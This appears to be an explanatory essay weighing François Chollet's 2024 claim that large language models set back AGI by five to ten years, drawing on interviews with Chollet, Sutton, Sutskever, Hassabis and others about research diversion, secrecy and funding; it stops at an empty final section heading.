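# Did large language models delay AGI? The argument that they diverted research and closed publication

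## What Chollet claimed in June 2024

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities would be as broad and adaptable as a person's. Researchers disagree about a more precise definition, and even more about how to build such a machine. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, are large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and then usually train further to follow instructions. Many people in the industry think LLMs can get all or most of the way to AGI. Some researchers think LLMs have instead delayed AGI by drawing people and money away from better ideas.

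François Chollet put a number on that view. He was then an AI researcher at Google, known for creating Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. On 11 June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest with more than a million dollars in prizes for solving a set of puzzles Chollet had designed. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both men about it the same day in a podcast episode, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop* (2024).

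### The statement and its setting

Patel and Chollet spent the first hour arguing about whether LLMs can reason. Knoop then joined them and complained that companies were keeping their most advanced work secret. He said that OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-4 with no technical detail, and that Google had done the same with Gemini, including for the work that let the model take in much longer inputs. Yet the open exchange of research had produced the transformer, the neural-network design on which LLMs are based. Knoop thought a closed field amounted to a bet that individual laboratories, rather than the wider research community, would make the breakthroughs.

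Chollet said that OpenAI had "single-handedly changed the game" and set back progress towards AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years", for two reasons. First, it had led the field to stop publishing its most advanced work, whereas four years earlier everyone had openly shared their best results. Second, it had set off the excitement around LLMs, which had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", so that new resources went to LLMs instead of other work. He described LLMs as "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI".

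He then said that AI progress was faster in 2015 and 2016 than in 2024, even though something like a thousand times fewer people worked on it, because they were exploring more directions. He did not say how he measured progress, and the thousand sounds like a figure of speech. In his view, the pace of progress depends on the variety of ideas being tried, and adding people to one idea does little. He also had a smaller complaint, that the big laboratories had tried his puzzles, got bad results and published nothing, so nobody outside could learn from the failure.

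Chollet did not explain how he arrived at five to ten years, and Patel did not ask. Chollet made the remark in conversation, on the day he launched a contest built on the idea that progress had stalled. New Savanna's *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (2024), a blog post published the same day, quoted the passage in full and linked it to a fear that companies would keep spending on LLMs solely because they had already invested large sums in them.

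The written version is more careful and gives no number of years. ARC Prize (2024), the non-profit behind the contest, made both complaints in its launch announcement. It traced the move to closed research to the release of GPT-4, when OpenAI withheld details and listed competition first among its reasons. It also argued that LLMs had shifted most research attention away from new architectures and algorithms, citing the more than $20 billion that went to "non-general AI companies" in 2023 and the many Google DeepMind researchers who had moved to work on Gemini to compete with OpenAI. The $20 billion is little evidence of what other approaches lost, because it measures only the money these companies received. The staff moves are better evidence, since a researcher who moves to Gemini stops working on something else.

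The announcement also contains the fullest form of Knoop's argument. Transformers came out of years of machine translation research, in which different laboratories published and built on one another's results. If AGI needs several more such ideas, a single laboratory would have to find them all by itself, which ARC Prize called "highly unlikely". Knoop's argument concerns the likelihood of discovery, whereas Chollet expressed a similar worry as an estimated delay.

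The organisers designed the contest as a partial remedy. They explained in ARC Prize's *day 1 update* that, to counter closed research, entrants had to put reproducible methods and code into the public domain to collect prize money. If someone solved the puzzles privately, the prize would stay open until someone else reproduced the work in public.

### Skill, intelligence and the puzzles

How much of this a reader accepts depends heavily on how they define AGI. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. ARC Prize correspondingly defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do.

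Knoop likes to explain this with card games. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, a podcast episode recorded about four weeks after the launch, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he could teach him an unfamiliar card game in a few hours. Engineers who have built a program that beats people at poker or Go cannot teach it another game that way. They have to start again with new algorithms and new training data, so on this definition the program has very little intelligence despite its great skill.

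OpenAI popularised a different definition, on which AGI is a system that can do most economically useful work as well as or better than people. Knoop conceded in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* that existing model designs might already be close to that goal. Someone who accepts this definition could therefore agree with everything Chollet says about learning efficiency and still conclude that LLMs brought AGI nearer.

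Chollet told Patel that an LLM is a kind of large memory that stores patterns for solving problems and fetches the one that fits. Training on more data adds patterns, he argued, which makes the model more useful but no better at handling new problems. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said the LLMs of the day could handle a shift of three or five because those are common on the internet, but failed at nine, although the method is the same. Patel countered that Google had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate into it. Chollet supposed that it had found a suitable template in its training data. Neither example settles much by itself, and it is hard to see what LLM output could have ruled out Chollet's answer.

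Chollet had, however, built a test called ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids first released in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the format. Each puzzle comes with a few worked examples, typically three, each pairing an input grid with the correct output. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the output for a new input, with two attempts allowed. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and none requires language or schooling, only notions that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

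Suppose each example shows a red block and a blue block on a black background. In the outputs, the blue block has stayed where it was and the red one has slid in a straight line until it touches the blue. The red block is always to the left of the blue one in the examples, but above it in the test grid. A person sees almost immediately that the red block should move down, although the puzzle includes no written rule. A solver that has only learned "move red to the right" gets it wrong.

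Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. The best program in the first public contest, in 2020, scored 20 per cent, and the best score had risen to about a third by the time the ARC Prize opened. OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, scored zero on the public evaluation puzzles when it was given them directly. Chollet and colleagues concluded that progress towards AGI had stalled between 2020 and early 2024, while AI systems grew larger and memorised more.

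That conclusion holds only if the puzzles measure general intelligence, which critics dispute. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Labenz, introducing his interview with Knoop, respectfully disagreed that progress had stalled. He had used LLMs intensively for three years and found their gains in reasoning unmistakable, though he thought it important that the best of them still struggled with the puzzles. Chollet was describing progress only up to June 2024. As *PotARCin* (2026) reports, reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering, have since brought scores on the first version of the puzzles close to the maximum, and ARC Prize has issued two successors.

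Chollet wanted more people to pursue program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits a few given examples. For the puzzle above, a researcher would supply a small vocabulary of operations: find the red shape, find the blue shape, move one towards the other, stop on contact. The computer tries combinations until one reproduces every example output, then runs that program on the test grid. Two or three examples can be enough to identify the rule. The number of combinations makes the search difficult. A vocabulary of 100 operations gives ten billion possible sequences of five, and each extra step multiplies the total by 100.

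Neural networks have the reverse problem, because their training makes good use of computing power but needs a great many examples. Chollet therefore proposed combining the two, with a neural network suggesting which programs to try first. He told Patel that a winning entry would probably borrow something from LLMs. Jack Cole's entry, one of the strongest, already used a small language model. It had reached about 35 per cent by test-time training, which means adjusting the model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before solving it. Chollet said such a model got 1 or 2 per cent without that step. His "off-ramp" charge is therefore narrower than it sounds. He accepted LLMs as a component but objected to making them ever larger and expecting general intelligence to result.

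### Five premises

Chollet did not set his argument out in steps. For it to work, at least five things have to be true:

1. Effort moved to LLMs. Researchers, money and computing power went there on a large scale.
2. Alternative approaches lost by it. Program synthesis and other routes not centred on LLMs ended up with less than they would otherwise have had.
3. Frontier methods stopped being shared. The leading laboratories kept back techniques that they would once have published.
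4. The lost work was on the path to AGI. With more support, or with access to the withheld methods, other researchers would have made advances that mattered.
5. The losses outweigh what LLMs contributed, in techniques, money and people drawn into the field.

Anyone can check whether effort moved to LLMs by counting papers or following investment. They can also check whether laboratories stopped sharing their methods, for example by comparing what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 with what it disclosed about earlier models.

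Whether alternative approaches lost out is partly a factual question and partly a counterfactual one. Imagine that 200 people worked on program synthesis before the boom and 300 after it, while AI research as a whole grew from 10,000 people to 100,000. The number working on program synthesis would have risen by half, but their share of the field would have fallen from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Whether the approach lost anything depends on how many people would have joined it without the boom, which cannot be determined from a head count.

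The remaining two premises, that the lost work led towards AGI and that its loss outweighs the gains, are counterfactual, and nobody can test them by rerunning the years after 2020 without GPT-3. Patel raised the main difficulty in his interview with Chollet. Patel's more optimistic friends agreed that scale alone would not suffice, but they expected to add deliberate reasoning on top of a large LLM fairly easily, within a couple of years. If they were right, the years spent on LLMs produced something that AGI needed anyway. Chollet answered that reasoning was the hard part and memory the easy part, and that the question was empirical. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model met a task unlike anything in its training data and adapted on the spot.

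The two causes do not depend on each other. Even if LLMs are the right route to AGI, secrecy could still slow everyone down, because each laboratory spends months rediscovering what its rivals already know. Researchers could also crowd into LLMs at the expense of other work even if every company published everything. Open publication might even speed the crowding, since published methods are easy to copy.

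Chollet's claim that LLMs diverted research also weakens his claim about secrecy. If LLMs lead away from AGI, knowing how to train them is less useful to anyone trying to reach it, and a researcher in program synthesis loses little by not knowing how OpenAI built GPT-4. The secrecy would then do the most harm where laboratories hide failures, or ideas unrelated to LLMs. Someone who counts both causes at full strength is probably counting some of the delay twice.

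"Single-handedly" also implies that without OpenAI, no other company would have started the rush to LLMs or stopped publishing, at least not for years. A reader could accept all five premises and still doubt this assumption, since Google had the transformer and the same commercial reasons for secrecy once the technology began to make money.

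## The case that language models cost AGI years

Chollet's estimate of five to ten years depends on his view that more data gives an LLM more skills without making it better at learning. If he is right, the industry has spent its money adding skills when a lack of skills was no longer holding AGI back. Several other well-known researchers also think LLMs or the rush to scale them crowded out better ideas, though they disagree about which ones.

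### Why more data would not help a model learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training gradually changes those values until the output fits the training data, like drawing a smooth curve through points on a graph. The curve is reliable between the points but not far from them. Chollet told Patel in the June 2024 interview that LLMs have the same limit. He said they can handle cases that resemble their training data, which he called local generalisation, but fail when a problem is truly unfamiliar.

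To challenge Chollet's view that LLMs only fetch stored procedures, Patel read him a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best models already scored 95 per cent. A class has 30 students, of whom a fifth are 12 years old, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought a model had to reason to answer this. Chollet replied that it needs only a stored template (take fractions of a total, then subtract them) and the new numbers. He was willing to call that reasoning, but he said that a person who has no template for a problem can build one from pieces of others, and he thought LLMs were very poor at this.

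Chollet conceded that language models do more than memorise. A model has a limited number of adjustable values, so training favours procedures that share parts, and this compression produces some real generalisation. He also agreed that larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples because they have more parts to reuse. Patel asked why a large enough model couldn't eventually acquire a general procedure for learning. Chollet answered that a fitted curve can only generalise locally, and that broader generalisation needs a different kind of model, one that searches for programs.

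He also did not think developers could get round the problem by training on everything, because the supply of possible tasks is endless and the world keeps changing. Many insects live well on behaviour fixed in their genes. He argued that if human life were as predictable, evolution would have given people fixed behaviour too, and they would not need intelligence. He said that a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left.

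Developers often justify larger models by pointing to scaling laws, measured relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it. Chollet objected that models can score well on the usual tests by using stored procedures, so a rising score shows only that the model has more of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, had made a similar point in 2022. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus recalled that the scaling laws in OpenAI's 2020 paper concerned how well a model predicts words, which he distinguished from comprehension.

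Chollet's main evidence was that LLMs did badly on his ARC-AGI puzzles. He told Patel that an LLM trained on some of the puzzles did fine on slight variations of them, so the failures were not caused by trouble reading a coloured grid as a string of symbols. Patel suggested that the middle layers of a transformer might already be assembling new programs. Chollet agreed that this was possible, but said such a model should be able to solve the puzzles, because a very short program can solve each one.

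That answer makes the argument depend on test results, whatever one thinks of the comparison with a curve. Reasoning models now score close to the maximum on the first version of the puzzles, so the argument's defenders can no longer point to the low scores of 2024 and have to explain the high ones. They can say that these models are more than scaled-up LLMs and include some of the search that Chollet wanted.

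### Why spending on scale would then be lost

In Chollet's view, researchers had already built the memory that AGI would need but not the intelligence, so when AGI arrives depends on how quickly they build the intelligence.

An invented example shows how that could cause a delay. Suppose program synthesis needs another 1,000 person-years of research, which would take 100 people ten years. If half of them leave to work on LLMs, and better LLMs don't speed up the remaining research, the other 50 need twenty years. The ten-year delay happens to match the top of Chollet's range, but nobody knows the real numbers.

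The example assumes that the 50 people would otherwise have stayed. Someone who came into AI because of ChatGPT, and would otherwise have worked in advertising, was not diverted from program synthesis. The example also assumes that half as many researchers take twice as long, which is rarely true of work that depends on somebody having the right idea.

The same difficulty applies to funding. Marcus estimated that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on the premise that more data and chips would be enough for AGI, and he called that premise misguided. Even if he is right, many of those investors wanted a product they could sell within a few years and would probably not have funded program synthesis instead.

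Even by Chollet's argument, some of the spending on LLMs was useful. He told Patel that intelligence without a large memory would have too little material to work with. His own design therefore needs something like the knowledge in an LLM, and further spending becomes wasteful only once that memory is good enough, though he did not say when that was. He also expected deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to keep paying off commercially as companies scaled it up.

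### What the other critics think researchers neglected

The complaint that language models divert research is older than ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned of "misdirected research effort" in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They were writing about the years since Google introduced BERT, an early transformer-based language model, in 2018. About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences in that period cited BERT. Researchers were measuring how well such models did on tests of language understanding, then writing new tests once the models had beaten the old ones.

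Bender and colleagues thought that none of this involved understanding, because the models learned from strings of words without access to their meaning. Other researchers had removed accidental clues from some test questions and shown that models had relied on those clues. On this view, work on these models took time away from methods that try to capture meaning, and from building language technology with smaller datasets, which people could check properly and which would suit more languages.

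The 26 per cent figure is a fair sign of how much attention BERT got, but papers can cite BERT in passing, and the figure doesn't show what the researchers citing it would have done instead. The goal the paper discusses is language understanding rather than AGI, so it is better evidence that researchers saw the crowding early than that AGI will come late.

Richard Sutton wants the field to return to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He helped to found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation but not what will happen as a result of an action, and that unexpected events do not change it. He added that an LLM has no goal, so nothing makes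 one answer better than another. Sutton wants systems that act, observe the consequences and keep learning for as long as they are in use.

Patel pointed out that models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which looks very much like pursuing a goal. Sutton accepted that a system could have the goal of finding a proof, but he said that mathematics means working out consequences by computation, whereas a system has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

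Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner with a related complaint, favours world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change so that a system can plan ahead. When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who publicly ridiculed him, but he has since become one of the most prominent critics of LLMs as a route to human-level intelligence.

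Llion Jones and Ilya Sutskever are more concerned with an unsolved problem, why machines need so much more data than people to learn, than with any particular method. Jones co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer and is now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In a March 2026 talk, recounted in MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), he compared self-driving cars with a 16-year-old, who learns to drive from perhaps a millionth of the data. He thinks too few researchers work on this gap because training on the whole internet has made it seem less urgent.

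Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with another who does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first.

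These researchers would have spent the money on different things. Sutton might well object to Chollet's plan, because writing a vocabulary of operations for program search builds in human knowledge. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that such methods eventually lose to general ones that make better use of computing power. If the critics' favoured approaches conflict, at least some of the neglected work was probably not on the path to AGI either. The argument for variety still holds, since nobody knew in advance which approach would succeed, but each critic can claim a smaller loss.

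### Dead end or component

The size of any delay depends largely on whether AGI will contain something like an LLM. Patel asked Sutton why researchers could not start with an LLM and then let it learn from experience. Sutton said this was not a bad idea in principle, but that in practice such attempts had always turned out badly. He said people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge, and then somebody with a more scalable method overtakes them, though he admitted he was speculating about the reason. If he is right, the years spent on LLMs produced very little that AGI will use.

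The others are more open to using today's technology. Chollet wants a neural network to guide the search for programs, and Marcus wrote that scaling might be part of the solution alongside "genuinely new ideas". Jones said in March 2026 that he had not become "anti-Transformer" and that there was still a great deal of value to extract from the design. Researchers will have lost less time developing today's technology if more of it ends up in the final system.

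Many researchers seem to share at least the doubts about scale. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that the field had not agreed that scale was sufficient. It is not evidence of a delay, because a respondent could believe that AGI needs an LLM plus one more invention, and that LLMs have saved the field ten years. The survey also predates the systems of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since.

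### Who or what is to blame

Chollet blames OpenAI, but the crowding that Bender and colleagues described began with BERT, a model whose design Google had published. Freely available software then made BERT and similar models easy for other researchers to use, so in that case openness contributed to the crowding.

VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* reported Jones's speech at the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2025, in which he argued that the influx of money and talent had itself narrowed research. He said that investors press for returns, and that researchers rush out papers because they assume three or four other groups are working on the same idea. In his account, academics choose safe projects they know they can publish, and even someone hired on a million dollars a year may feel obliged to prove their worth with easy results. The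 transformer, by contrast, came out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard sketches at Google, with no pressure from management.

Jones is hardly neutral, since he told the same audience that freedom to explore helps Sakana recruit. His best example also partly weakens his argument. He said that before the transformer, researchers spent their time making small improvements to recurrent neural networks, then the dominant design, and that the transformer made that work seem irrelevant almost at once. So the field had concentrated on one method before OpenAI had any part in that, and a handful of people still found a better one.

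Sutskever argues that companies favoured scaling because it carried less risk. A company that buys more data and computing power can be fairly sure of getting a better model, whereas one that pays people to look for new ideas may get nothing. He told Patel that scaling had therefore "sucked out all the air in the room", almost the same image Chollet had used, and had left the world with more companies than ideas. On this account, any well-funded laboratory would have done much the same once it knew about scaling. OpenAI helped spread that knowledge by publishing its 2020 paper.

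The critics also give conflicting evidence about secrecy. Marcus said AI companies were in a price war because they all knew basically the same recipe, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that secrecy delayed the field by years. Jones, however, wants researchers to share what they find even if it does some harm to their own companies.

Sutskever gave the most telling example of secrecy. When Patel asked how a machine might learn as people do, he replied that he had many opinions but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail. If his ideas are good, keeping them private could do far more harm than OpenAI's silence about how it trained GPT-4, because his ideas concern the ability that the critics say language models lack.

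### Which critics claim a delay

Only Chollet gives a number of years. Jones, who comes closest to agreeing with him, said researchers could reach their goal "much faster" if they explored more and shared their findings, according to VentureBeat. Bender and colleagues asked whether the work on large models had brought language understanding any closer. Marcus was mainly warning investors that they were likely to lose money.

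Sutskever told Patel in late 2025 that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away. He did not say that the system would have arrived earlier without LLMs, so his forecast does not support the claim that they delayed AGI.

He also said that researchers gained computing power during the years of scaling. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but lacked the computers to show that they worked. Now researchers can test many ideas without the largest machines. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. The boom may therefore have left researchers with fewer ideas but much better means of testing them, and he did not try to estimate which effect was larger.

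By March 2026 Jones sounded even less as if he thought a decade had been lost. MUIP reported his view that AGI, taken literally, had arguably arrived with LLMs, because they can attempt any task. He could also "imagine" the futurist Ray Kurzweil being right that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He also described abandoning a machine-learning framework because it was too complicated to write. A year later he tried again, with Anthropic's model Claude writing more than 95 per cent of the code, and had a usable prototype within weeks. He then thought of a better design and rebuilt the framework in a long weekend.

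## The case that language models laid the foundation and enlarged the field

Jones had given up on his framework until an LLM could write most of it. Defenders of LLMs think the whole field now benefits from such help. They also argue that LLMs gave later systems knowledge to start from, and that ChatGPT's success brought in money that AI research would never otherwise have received. These three arguments don't depend on one another.

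### A starting point for trial and error

Reinforcement learning rewards a system for succeeding, so a system that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with 100 possible moves at each. A system that guesses at random will find the proof once in 100 billion billion attempts, or in practice never. A model that has learned from a lot of written mathematics and picks the right move 80 per cent of the time will find it about once in nine attempts, and training can then build on those successes.

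Patel made this argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, after failing to persuade Sutton in person. He wrote that reinforcement learning from scratch could not have produced a model that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad or writes whole applications. The model first needed a "prior", or set of initial beliefs, which it got from human writing. Patel borrowed Sutskever's comparison of training text to fossil fuel. The supply of fossil fuel is limited, but people could not have gone from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants without it.

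Patel's other example was Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began with records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned from scratch. Both played better than any person, and AlphaZero was stronger. Patel thinks that for AGI, too, a method that needs no human data will probably prove better in the end, but that the first AGI could still start from human data.

The example also supports Sutton's argument, since AlphaZero did not need the human games. But unlike most real problems, Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and it gives even an untrained program frequent rewards, because a program that plays against itself wins about half the time.

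Sutton had told Patel that a prior must be a first guess about something the system can later check, and that predicting text offers nothing to check. Patel answered in his essay that the useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from results that can be checked, such as whether a program runs. He compared Sutton's complaint to telling someone who is pasteurising milk to stop boiling it because people drink it cold. Patel seems right, because companies do train LLMs this way and the models improve. He does not address Sutton's other worry, that researchers who start with human knowledge become too attached to it.

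Patel also conceded that a model may write tens of thousands of word fragments and then learn only whether its final answer was right, which is very little information for so much work. Animals learn far more from what they observe along the way. He thought developers might be able to add continual learning to LLMs, perhaps by letting a model decide when to train itself on new material, but was "genuinely agnostic" about whether this would work.

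OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that better pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of data, makes all the later steps easier. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas, so it learns faster. Brockman was promoting a forthcoming model, but his description fits the arithmetic of the ten-step proof.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, made a stronger claim. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, asked him at Davos in January whether the weaknesses of current systems came from the LLM approach itself. Hassabis said he was sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose models that include LLMs, would be "the key component of the final AGI systems", and doubted only whether they would be the sole one. If pressed, he would guess that AGI needs one or two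 more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning.

Fortune (2026) reported from the same meeting that Hassabis and LeCun both thought LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence. The two disagree more than this suggests. Hassabis told Kantrowitz he disagreed with LeCun's view that the models are a dead end.

Hassabis had an interest in defending language models because he was in charge of Gemini, but he had made his name with a rival approach, reinforcement learning. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of DeepMind published when he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August, says he thought little of language models while reinforcement learning was succeeding at his laboratory. OpenAI then overtook the laboratory. His present view therefore carries more weight than that of someone who had always backed LLMs.

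### Whether LLMs were necessary

This doesn't prove that AGI research had to go through LLMs. A researcher applying reinforcement learning to a wide range of problems in 2024 would naturally have started with an LLM, because companies had already spent billions of dollars on them. If companies had spent that money on models trained on video or in simulated worlds, the same researcher might have started with those, and people might now call them indispensable.

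Hassabis gave Kantrowitz examples that support both sides. He described DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as hybrids of neural networks and other techniques. Neither contains an LLM. He also mentioned AlphaEvolve, which combines LLMs with evolutionary methods, which repeatedly alter candidate solutions and keep the best. AlphaGo and AlphaFold each work in one narrow area, and an LLM adds general knowledge. So LLMs have clearly been useful for making such hybrids more general, but another source of general knowledge might also have worked.

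Patel's comparison with fossil fuels has a similar gap. A country may need coal to industrialise but keep burning it for decades after it could have started replacing it. Even if AGI research needed some LLMs, that does not mean every new generation was worth its cost, or that nearly every large laboratory had to build its own.

Chollet's own plans allow for a contribution from today's technology, though its size is hard to judge. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that in 2025 he still wanted a neural network to guide the search for programs and proposed using deep learning to extract reusable building blocks from massive datasets.

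By March 2026 his new laboratory, Ndea, was trying to replace more of the existing methods. Chollet discussed its work in *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), an episode of Lightcone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator. The automatic summary in Summify's *François Chollet* describes a system that would store what it learns as the shortest program that explains the data, rather than as a huge collection of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting those numbers, cannot search for short programs, so Ndea is working on a substitute called "symbolic descent".

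If that succeeds, AGI may share little of an LLM's design. But Chollet also suggested that AGI might consist of fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large knowledge base. An LLM is an obvious source for that knowledge.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, TechRadar, October 2026) retells the argument as one about money going to LLMs "at the expense of other avenues or architectures", which suggests a fixed sum to divide. Those who think LLMs enlarged the field reply that the sum was never fixed, because investors wanted a product that sold and without one would have put their money into something other than AI.

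DeepMind's early finances offer some support. Huxiu says that after founding the company in 2010, Hassabis gave up nearly half its shares to a group led by the investor Peter Thiel for $2.3 million.

Elon Musk later invested $5 million, and a round in 2013 raised $25 million. Hassabis grew tired of proving the company's worth to one investor after another, and he sold it to Google for $650 million, plus computing power and the freedom to run it independently. This account is based on a biography and a documentary. Its author, who works at a Chinese AI laboratory, admits that much of the material is gossip, so the exact sums may be unreliable.

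Private investors gave a leading AGI company between $2.3 million and $25 million at a time, but Google paid far more for a research laboratory years before ChatGPT. Some money would probably have come without LLMs, though plausibly much less.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave a version of the growth reply that does not depend on where investors would otherwise have put their money. He observed that the number of AI researchers had grown at a pace unprecedented in science, and argued that the computing power bought for LLMs would be ready for whatever replaced them. In his view, companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, so a new design invented in 2030 could skip that wait if a frontier laboratory backed it.

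Some of the new money has already reached the sceptics. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a few who left frontier companies to build something else. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI to develop world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he still considered LLMs a dead end. Large companies can also fund both kinds of work. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google had enough researchers to pursue both scaling and entirely new designs "with maximum force".

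But a bigger industry does not give every researcher more to work with. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis said his company now had to balance serving its users with training new models. Some of the chips bought during the boom are therefore used to answer users' questions. Semafor added that more organisations were competing for limited resources, which could leave a small laboratory worse off even while total spending rises. It also said that DeepMind had spent years under no pressure to contribute to Google's profits and was now central to its products. The boom therefore put commercial demands on DeepMind researchers who already had money.

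Hassabis regrets some of this. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* quotes him as saying he would have "left it in the lab for longer" and done more work like AlphaFold. Dubach adds that Hassabis wanted an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the world's best scientists would work carefully towards general intelligence for a decade or two. Under that plan, science might have gained a great deal, and AGI might well have arrived later. The history Hassabis would have preferred is therefore a poor example of the faster progress Chollet thinks the field lost.

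Chollet answers the growth argument by saying that the alternatives need much more than a small share of the new money. According to Summify's summary of the March 2026 podcast, he suggested that other ideas, including genetic algorithms and neglected research from the 1970s and 1980s, could produce comparable breakthroughs if they received comparable investment. The summary puts the chance that Ndea's own approach will succeed at around 10 to 15 per cent.

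A single bet on an alternative with a 10 per cent chance of success would probably fail, but ten unrelated bets at those odds would have about a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Growth in funding therefore answers Chollet's complaint much better if the money reaches many different ideas than if it goes mainly to a few famous sceptics.

He sounded less gloomy about the field than in 2024, at least in the summary. He accepted that scaling was still driving progress, though he did not think it was the best route. He said AGI could arrive as early as 2030. Hassabis had told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. A few months later he told an audience at Stanford that he expected it in 2030, give or take a year. Marcus compared the two forecasts in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* and preferred the slower one.

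Chollet and Hassabis disagree about LLMs and define AGI differently, but they now give similar dates for its arrival. This makes it harder to describe the LLM years as a period when the field stood still. It doesn't refute the claim of a delay, since Chollet can expect AGI in 2030 and still believe it could have come sooner.

### Language models as research tools

LLMs can also speed up work on unrelated approaches, because a researcher in program synthesis, for example, still has to write software, run experiments and find out why they failed. Jones's framework is a useful example because he criticizes the field's dependence on transformers.

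Brockman gave a broader estimate in R&D World's report, saying that recent models had gone from being able to do about 20 per cent of a person's tasks to about 80 per cent. He was speaking loosely about work in general, on behalf of a company that sells the models, so the figure is weak evidence about AI research in particular. He also said that a model had taken 12 hours to solve a problem that a physicist had been working on for some time. That story is hard to judge without knowing how often the model fails on similar problems.

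Even an accurate count of tasks would not measure how much faster research goes. Suppose writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project, and an LLM makes that part five times faster. The project now takes 68 days. If the code took no time, the project would still take 60, because the researcher has to choose what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

According to Summify's account, Chollet attributes LLMs' particular success at coding to tests that clearly show whether a program works, and he does not take it as proof that the models are better at handling unfamiliar problems. Researchers have no quick test for which neglected idea deserves the next five years of work. If choosing ideas is what holds AGI back, faster coding will help less than the laboratories hope, though it lets researchers try more ideas before they choose.

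The benefit also came late. If researchers neglected other approaches from about 2020, and useful coding tools arrived several years afterwards, the speedup from those tools has to make up for the lost time. Recovering five lost years would take ten years if research ran at one and a half times its old speed, or five years if it ran at twice its old speed.

The recovery would be quicker if the tools kept improving. Alexander expects growth in research to speed up further once AI systems can contribute to it. Patel says that if LLMs reach AGI first, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's ideas. On that view, letting LLMs invent Sutton's kind of AI could be the quickest way to get it, but this assumes that LLMs can reach AGI without it.

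### How soon a replacement could arrive

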